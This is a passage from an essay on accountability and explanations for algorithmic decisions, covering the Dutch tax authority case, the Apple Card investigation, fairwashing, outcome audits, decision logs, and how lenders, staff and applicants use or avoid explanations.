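The consequences came from a regulator, the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens). In 2020 it found the tax authority's use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory, and it later imposed a fine of €2.75 million, Nextens reported. According to Nextens' *Fiscus werkte tegen in het onderzoek van de Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens*, the regulator's chair complained that the tax authority had misled investigators several times and hadn't always told the truth immediately. Parents had even less chance of getting an honest answer, since they had none of the regulator's powers.

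### Apple Card: reasons for the regulator but not the customer

In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur wrote on Twitter that Apple's new credit card had offered him a limit 20 times higher than his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. He blamed sex discrimination and complained that a customer service agent couldn't explain the difference. One of Apple's co-founders then described a similar gap between his limit and his wife's.

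The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) describes the inquiry that followed. Goldman Sachs, the bank that made the credit decisions, could identify the factors behind every decision that people had complained to the department about. These included credit scores, debts, income and missed payments, and none was unlawful. But the customers hadn't known this. American law requires lenders to explain a refusal but not a low credit limit, and the bank made new customers wait six months before they could appeal.

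Some complaints also rested on a misunderstanding. Many couples believed that sharing their finances entitled them to the same terms, but spouses typically had different credit records, since one might be named on the mortgage and the other not. A short explanation such as "you have one credit card and no mortgage in your name" would probably have settled many of these complaints at the start. Explaining individual decisions would have come closest to being enough in this case, out of the three.

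A list of lawful factors for each woman still couldn't have answered the accusation of discrimination, because an unfair lender could produce the same kind of list as a fair one. The department therefore analysed data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants. It found similar outcomes for men and women with equivalent credit characteristics, and no evidence of unlawful discrimination.

Before any of this, and within days of the complaints on Twitter, the bank reviewed the two couples' files, raised both women's limits to match their husbands', and ended the six-month wait. Publicity seems to have worked faster than any formal procedure, as Bovens's account of informal consequences would suggest, but few customers can count on their complaints reaching millions of people.

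In June 2020 Apple and the bank also began offering some refused applicants recourse, by promising to approve them if they followed step-by-step instructions such as paying on time and reducing card debt. By March 2021 more than 70,000 people had enrolled and nearly 5,000 had received a card. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how many of the 5,000 would have qualified anyway.

Explanations might also help people find mistakes in their records. The New York State Department of Financial Services cites a 2013 federal study in which 5% of consumers had errors in their credit reports serious enough to raise their cost of borrowing. A notice that names the damaging entry could help these people a lot, provided that somebody then corrects it. The department also quotes the writer Cathy O'Neil, who describes the process of correcting such errors as "slow to the point of tortuous".

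### Choosing an explanation that looks fair

The explanations discussed so far were missing, late or impossible to check. Martens and colleagues warn that an organisation can also use explanations to create an "illusion of accountability", in which people feel they have received reasons while the real reasons go unexamined. They imagine a carmaker that responds to a crash by publishing explanations about poor road conditions and human error. These may all be correct, but they leave out that the car braked late. An organisation can also give just enough information to discourage further questions.

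*Fairwashing* (2019) describes software that could help a firm choose a misleading explanation. The firm keeps its unfair black box and looks for a readable model that agrees with it on most cases but appears fairer. It then shows the readable model to an auditor as an explanation. The paper calls this rationalisation, and its algorithm, LaundryML, lists candidate models. A firm can do the same with the explanation of a single decision. It doesn't have to change the black box itself, whereas the models that fooled LIME and SHAP had to be disguised.

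Suppose a lender's black box decides on 100 women and 100 men:

| | Women refused | Men refused | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | 40 | 20 | 20 points |
| Readable model shown to the auditor | 30 | 30 | 0 points |

The readable model approves 10 of the women whom the black box refused, and refuses 10 of the men whom the black box approved. These 20 changes remove the gap in approvals between women and men. The two models still agree on 180 of the 200 applicants, so the lender can truthfully tell the auditor that its explanation is 90% accurate.

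Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, found that such explanations can also cover later decisions about people they weren't built for, and can transfer from one black box to another. They conclude that these explanations will be difficult to detect in practice. They propose measuring the risk by calculating how fair or unfair an accurate explanation could be made to look. In the example, a model that agreed with the black box on 90% of applicants could show a gap from 0 to 40 points. At 98% agreement, the range would shrink to 16 to 24 points, and the lender could no longer hide the problem. These ranges are outer limits, because a readable model with exactly the right disagreements may not exist.

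### Testing outcomes

The auditor in this example can see the gap by counting refusals, without the readable model. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) examines more generally what a regulator gains from a simple summary of a complex model. For our auditor, that depends on what the summary covers. A summary of how income and debt affect the lender's decisions could be nearly accurate and still leave out how women are treated. Two refusal rates are a much cruder summary, but they show the gap the auditor has to police.

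A difference in outcomes needs interpretation, however. Suppose another lender receives applications from 1,000 men and 1,000 women.

| | Men approved | Women approved |
|---|---|---|
| No missed payments | 560 of 800 (70%) | 420 of 600 (70%) |
| Missed payments | 40 of 200 (20%) | 80 of 400 (20%) |
| All applicants | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) |

Women are 10 percentage points less likely to get a loan, but the difference disappears when the auditor compares people with similar payment records. Regression, the method the New York regulator used, makes this kind of comparison for many characteristics at once.

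However, if missed payments turned out to predict default poorly, this lender would be refusing more women for no good reason, and the comparison within each row would not show it. The department accepts that lawful factors such as income and credit history can reflect the effects of past discrimination. An auditor therefore needs a faithful explanation as well as an outcome test, to see which factors the lender should have to justify.

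Outcome tests also do little to help an individual. If our applicant's bank wrongly recorded a missed payment, an analysis of 400,000 applications would almost certainly not reveal the error, but the applicant would find it in a letter that listed two missed payments.

### Access and records

Someone still has to get the information needed for an outcome test or a recalculation. In New York, the regulator obtained the underwriting data and several thousand pages of records and written answers, and interviewed both companies and the people who had complained. The Dutch regulator's complaint that it was misled suggests that auditors should be able to take data directly from a system instead of relying on the organisation's account of it. Outside groups can help people use what auditors find. In 2026, Amnesty International published a report on risk profiling with scientific and legal arguments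 that lawyers, judges and officials can use to contest such systems.

Access is of little use if the organisation has kept no records. The Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2022), the Dutch junior finance minister, sent parliament an analysis of the people the risk model had selected between 2014 and 2019. According to the agency's 2024 study, that analysis also covered why nobody can reconstruct the selections. A family may therefore never learn whether it would still have been checked if the model had ignored nationality.

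*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (2021) offers a framework for accountable systems based on letting others review them. Our lender, for example, could log the inputs, the version of the formula, the score, the cutoff, the officer's own reasons and the letter it sent. If the bank later admitted that both missed payments were its mistake, anyone with the log could rerun the formula and get a score of 490, which means approval, even if the lender had since replaced the model.

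A log can be incomplete or false, and keeping one means holding more personal data for longer. Keeping a log also doesn't oblige anybody to act on what it shows. Houston's school district could have had its scores recalculated but objected to paying for it. A lender's rules would therefore also need to state who can demand a new calculation, who pays, and how soon the lender must change a wrong decision.

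## How explanations change the way organisations decide

A log helps outsiders check a lender's decisions afterwards. The lender's staff see explanations much earlier, and how they use them can affect which model the lender chooses, what it tells applicants and who gets a loan.

### Who uses explanations inside a firm

Before large language models were widely used, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019) interviewed about 50 people from roughly 30 organisations for *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, an early study of this question. They found that explanations mostly served the engineers who built the models and wanted to find faults before release. Shapley values were the most common kind of attribution.

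One company in the study helped banks explain their credit models. Before a bank launched a model, its risk analysts used Shapley values to check that the model relied on the inputs a person would use. Loan officers could also see these values, but applicants couldn't.

The organisations kept explanations internal because the explanations often conflicted with what subject experts believed, some took too long to compute, and some risked revealing private data. One insurer, for example, wanted to show drivers which past customers had most influenced their premiums, but the calculation was too slow. When it did finish, it often picked out very unusual drivers who influenced everybody's premium.

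Bhatt, Andrus and colleagues followed this up with a one-day workshop for academics, companies, lawyers and policymakers, because these groups had rarely discussed the subject together (*Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders*, 2020). By 2026 researchers were designing explanations for both audiences. Cheng, Wang and Ghose describe a mortgage process in which an AI recommends a decision, and the loan officer and the applicant need different explanations of it (*LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making*, 2026). This is a description of a typical process rather than a survey, so we can't tell from it how many lenders now give applicants a useful explanation.

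### Presenting decisions that staff can't change

*'Let Me Explain'* (Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić, 2025) studied three workplaces where managers had handed decisions to an AI system but still expected staff to explain them. The staff were loan consultants at a large German bank, seed sorters at a plant breeding company, and recruiters at a consumer goods firm. The researchers observed the bank for about 31 days and each of the other two workplaces for at least 170. They also interviewed the staff and the people who received the explanations, whom they call clients.

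Researchers identified four practices. In *masking*, staff hide the AI's output and give reasons from their own expertise. In *showcasing*, they present the output openly and keep their own judgment out of it. In *enhancing*, they add new expertise to the output, and in *calibrating*, they redesign it so that clients can use it without much help.

| | Bank | Seed company | Consumer goods firm |
|---|---|---|---|
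| AI decides | Who gets a loan | Which seeds to keep | Which candidates get an interview |
| Staff who explain | Loan consultants | Seed sorters | Recruiters |
| Clients | Customers | Supply chain managers | Senior managers |
| First practice | Masking | Masking | Showcasing |
| Later practice | Masking | Enhancing | Calibrating |
| Clients' final response | Unconvinced | Asked sorters for advice | Used the scores in interviews |

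At the bank, consultants entered a customer's details into the AI. If it refused the loan, it produced a page of reasons, which often baffled the consultants. One couldn't understand why a customer with an above-average income and no debts had an "unstable financial situation". The consultants feared that customers would think consultants were no longer needed, so they kept the screen turned away and gave their own reasons. One admitted that it was convenient to blame new income thresholds, since the customer couldn't tell whether this was true.

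In one meeting, a consultant blamed the customer's credit history. The customer said he had no outstanding debts, and the consultant insisted that there must be an entry he didn't know about. If there was no such entry, the customer could waste weeks looking for it. An invented reason would also violate the EU's requirement to explain the procedure actually applied.

Customers rarely objected. They assumed the consultant knew best, or decided to try another bank. Most customers apply for a loan only once or a few times over several years, so the consultants rarely found out that an explanation had failed, and they went on masking. By 2025 the bank's management was worried that customers would see no point in visiting a branch.

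The seed sorters had always judged seeds by sight and touch. Their new machines used x-rays and other images and sorted the seeds immediately, so nobody could reverse a decision. When a batch did badly, the sorters at first blamed colour or size, even if the model had used something else. But the supply chain managers had to decide which country to send each batch to, and explanations like "colour" didn't help them.

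The managers complained, and the sorters had to respond because the two groups worked together all the time. The sorters studied the machines' images and noticed patterns that might mean slow or uneven growth. A sorter could then point to part of an image and say that some of these seeds might come up late. Managers began to consult the sorters when they were unsure about a batch, and used the images in negotiations with buyers.

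The recruiters started from a weaker position because senior managers had doubted their judgment for years, so they welcomed a score that looked objective. The score impressed the managers until they tried to use it. When a recruiter told one of them that a personality score of 59 was low, the manager asked why. The recruiters then spent four months working with the developers on a new report that described each score in words, compared the candidate with high-performing and low-performing employees, and suggested interview questions about the candidate's weaker traits.

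Clients accepted explanations that were specific to the case and helped them with their next decision, such as where to send the seeds or what to ask a candidate. They were dissatisfied with explanations that could have applied to almost anyone. According to Mayer and colleagues, staff hid the AI from clients who respected their expertise and showcased the AI to those who didn't, and they improved their explanations only if they met the same clients often enough to learn what those clients needed.

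Three workplaces are too few to separate these conditions from other differences. In two of them, the managers were colleagues who had to work with the explanations, whereas the bank's customers could leave. The bank was also the only workplace where the clients were the people affected by the decision, and they received the worst explanations.

Clients can accept an explanation that doesn't reflect how the model made its decision. A sorter's remark about late growth may be a sound reading of the image without being the reason the machine rejected a seed. Similarly, comparing a candidate with successful employees doesn't show how the model selected the candidate. Nor does a client's acceptance show that the decision was good. In the MIT Solve experiment that Wright reported on, written reasons made evaluators follow an AI more often without improving their decisions.

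### Experts who can overrule the system

The loan consultants invented reasons partly because they had to defend a decision they couldn't change. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, studied radiologists at a major American hospital, who made the final judgment themselves. Three departments used AI tools, one for lung cancer, one for breast cancer and one for estimating bone age. In all three, the tools' results often differed from a radiologist's first judgment and came without an explanation, which made the radiologists less certain.

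Only the lung cancer radiologists regularly used the AI's results to improve their own judgments. They had developed what Lebovitz and colleagues call "AI interrogation practices", ways of relating the AI's result to their own reasoning and resolving any disagreement between the two. This took a lot of effort, and the radiologists were already overworked. In the other two departments, radiologists either ignored the AI or accepted its results without much reflection.

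A radiologist who can overrule an AI therefore doesn't have to make up an excuse for rejecting its result, but may never find out whether the AI had detected something they missed. Our loan officer could face the same problem. An officer who can overrule a score of 410 still needs time to find out what produced it, and without that time will probably either trust the score or ignore it.

### Preferring not to know

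Even an officer with enough time may not want an explanation. Chan tested this with participants who acted as loan officers for a private American lender. According to the trial's registration, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (Chan, 2025), participants would see two real borrowers and choose whether the lender should approve a 10,000-dollar loan for both or for only one. The lender would act on a participant's response if the experimenter drew it at random.

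An AI had rated one borrower as low risk and the other as high risk. Participants could choose whether to see this prediction and, in many versions of the experiment, whether to see an explanation of it. Some received a fixed bonus of $0.50. The others received $1 only if the loan was repaid, which aligned their incentives with the lender's.

Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, which summarises a December 2025 version of Chan's paper, reports that about 80% of participants chose to see the prediction and about 45% chose to see the explanation. Participants paid based on repayment were more likely to look at the prediction but less likely to look at the explanation. The investment research library Altiorem reports in its summary of the paper that avoidance of explanations increased by 8.8 percentage points. The Harvard summary reports an increase of about 10 points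 for a version that drew attention to checking the AI for unfairness.

Chan interprets this as wilful ignorance. Participants paid on repayment stood to gain by following the AI, but an explanation might reveal that it had penalised a borrower for their race or gender. If participants didn't look, they could take the bonus without facing this. To check this interpretation, the experiment also replaced race and gender with an arbitrary detail, whether a borrower's phone number was odd or even. The difference between the two bonus groups then almost vanished, so participants weren't simply trying to avoid extra reading.

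According to Altiorem, participants were 7.4 percentage points more likely to treat the two borrowers equally when the explanation showed that race and gender had raised the predicted risk. That was a relative increase of 40.6%, which implies a rise from about 18% to about 26%.

Avoiding the explanation didn't protect people from blame. Other participants could pay one cent to take a dollar from someone's bonus. They imposed penalties worth 13.3% of earnings on people whose pay depended on repayment and who accepted a biased recommendation. The penalties were 51% higher for those who had chosen not to find out whether race and gender mattered.

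A second experiment found a reason for avoiding explanations that was unrelated to conscience. An AI had labelled a loan as high risk, and the borrower had a two-year gap in employment. Participants stated how much they would pay to learn whether the gap had caused the label. They then learned that the borrower had spent those two years studying full-time for a professional certificate.

This news made the explanation more valuable. If the gap had caused the label, the AI had probably misread it, and the participant could discount the warning. If something else had caused the label, the warning still stood. Yet the amount participants would pay for the explanation fell by 25.6%. It rose by 23.7% after a short tutorial took them through the reasoning. Our loan officer could make the same mistake after reading a letter from the applicant's bank about a wrongly recorded payment. The officer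 would still need to know how much the missed payments counted, even if the letter seemed to settle the matter.

These participants were recruited online, and at most a dollar of their bonus depended on the loan. A real loan officer may have a larger bonus at stake but also face a larger risk, because their employer or a court could find out what they chose not to read. The experiment can't show which would matter more at a bank. It does suggest that lenders who pay officers a bonus when loans are repaid shouldn't hide explanations behind an optional button. They could show the explanations by default, or have someone without such a bonus review them.

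### Rules that are easy to defend

Organisations may also change a model to make its decisions easier to explain. The financial firms that Bhatt and colleagues interviewed had to put every model through an internal audit, with reviews by their risk and legal teams. One data scientist working with 60 inputs wondered whether five might work equally well. Another organisation, trying to detect drowsy drivers, used complex networks to recognise yawns and closed eyes, then combined the results with a simple model so that staff could see which signs had affected the outcome.

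Suppose our lender handles 10,000 applications a year, refuses 4,000 of them, and has to choose between its scorecard and a black box. The black box would make 200 fewer mistakes, and each mistake costs 1,000, so it would save 200,000. But each of its refusals would take ten more minutes to explain. If staff time costs 40 an hour, that would add about 27,000 (4,000 × 1/6 × 40).

Staff time alone therefore wouldn't justify choosing the scorecard unless each refusal took an extra 75 minutes. But if the black box made only 20 fewer mistakes, it would save 20,000, and the scorecard would be cheaper. The lender should also consider the chance that its post-hoc explanations are wrong for thousands of applicants. This could lead to lawsuits that cost far more than the staff time, and avoiding that risk is part of the reason to choose the scorecard.

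Audits can also favour inputs that experts already believe in. Bhatt and colleagues found that organisations generally treated experts' judgment as the standard for a correct explanation. The company that advised banks distrusted LIME because its explanations didn't fit people's intuitions. Checking explanations against expert judgment can catch accidental patterns in the training data, but it can also lead organisations to remove surprising inputs that are useful. An analyst who can't explain why having no checking account helped applicants in the German credit data might delete that input and make the predictions worse. The analyst would be less suspicious of a familiar input such as income, even if it predicted little.

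Some good reasons are also hard to put into words. Before the German bank introduced its AI, one loan consultant had learned to be suspicious of customers whose monthly spending varied a lot. Consultants could also approve a borderline customer at a higher interest rate. But when they explained a refusal, they tended to cite something simple, such as existing debt. If an organisation accepts only reasons that staff can state simply, staff may start to base their decisions on those reasons too.

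In the recruitment study, senior managers built their interview questions around candidates' weaker traits once the new reports highlighted them. One manager wanted to hire a candidate despite doubting her motivation, and cited her AI score, the highest of all the candidates, as an important reason. The score gave the manager a concrete reason to cite, although it didn't resolve the doubt about her motivation.

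### When applicants learn the rule

Applicants change their behaviour too once they know what a lender looks for. In models of strategic users, people learn a rule and respond to it whenever doing so leaves them better off. Whether disclosing the rule helps the lender depends on how applicants' responses affect the chance of repayment.

Suppose the lender earns 1,000 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses 4,000 on one that the borrower doesn't. It breaks even if the borrower has an 80% chance of repaying. It has refused 100 applicants who each have a 70% chance, and now tells them that a lower debt ratio would get them approved. They all reach the cutoff, in one of two ways:

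| What the applicants do | Chance of repaying | Lender's expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Pay off some debt | 90% | +50,000 |
| Move debt into a relative's name | 70% | −50,000 |

If the lender had kept the rule secret and refused them all, the result would have been zero. In this example, openness pays if more than half of the applicants really reduce their debt. More generally, it pays if:

s × G > (1 − s) × L

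Here s is the share of applicants whose response makes them good borrowers, G is the lender's average gain on each of them, and L is its average loss on each of the others.

Openness about a decision rule can help even if following the rule doesn't improve anyone's finances. Suppose a lender has refused another 100 applicants, of whom 60 would repay and 40 wouldn't. The lender can't tell them apart, and approving them all would lose 100,000. It announces that it will approve anyone who keeps a detailed budget for six months. If 50 of those who would repay and five of those who wouldn't do this, the lender gains 30,000 (50 × 1,000 − 5 × 4,000). If 20 of those who wouldn't repay do it instead of five, the lender loses 30,000. The rule works only if people who would default find it much harder to follow than people who would repay.

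A rule that is profitable for the lender can be wasteful for the applicants who follow it. Fifty good borrowers have to keep a budget for six months only because the lender can't recognise them. The ten who don't keep one still get no loan, although they would have repaid it.

Secrecy also has drawbacks. Applicants can work out parts of a hidden rule by applying several times or paying an adviser, which favours people with money. A lender that hides its rule also loses customers who would have paid off their debts if they had known it would help.

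The lender can also change its inputs before it explains them. Records of missed payments usually come from other lenders, so applicants can't easily fake them. A debt ratio is easier to disguise, so the lender could check who really owes the money or give the ratio less weight. Giving it less weight would make the formula less accurate on past applicants, but might make it more accurate on future ones who know the rule. Since the law already requires lenders to give reasons for many refusals, choosing inputs that still work after disclosure seems a better plan than relying on secrecy.

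### The work of explaining

Explaining decisions well takes time and has to be part of someone's job. Herrmann (2026), in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, looks at predictive maintenance, where AI forecasts which machines will need repair. He describes specialists who interpret the AI's output together, adapt how they work and refine the rules for improving the system. He warns that managers' instructions take effect only as far as they become part of everyday practice, and that managers need convincing the extra effort is worthwhile.

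Mayer and colleagues show what this effort involves. The recruiters' new report took four months. The seed sorters held weekly meetings with the supply chain managers, ran small research projects to compare image patterns with how the seeds grew, and trained other staff to read the images.

For our lender, the routine work would take longer than the meetings. Ten extra minutes on each of 4,000 refusals comes to about 667 hours a year. If two loan officers and an analyst met for an hour a week, 50 weeks a year, to discuss explanations that had confused people, the meetings would take 150 hours of staff time. They could save time on the refusals if they led to clearer letters.

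The lender would have to bring applicants' questions into those meetings, because applicants don't return every week as the supply chain managers did. It could call a sample of refused applicants, ask what reason they were given and whether the facts were right, and compare their answers with the log. At the German bank, such calls might have revealed that consultants were making up reasons.

A language model could draft the letters, and Mayer and colleagues suggest that such models may help staff adapt explanations to each client. But they may also explain decisions to clients directly and leave staff with less to do. The recruiters were already moving towards this, and one said their dream was to "let the tool speak for itself". Their choices about benchmarks and wording were no longer visible in the report, which looked automatic, so the firm might eventually see little reason to keep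 the recruiters in the briefings. If it removed them, it would lose the people who had noticed that managers didn't know what a score of 59 meant.
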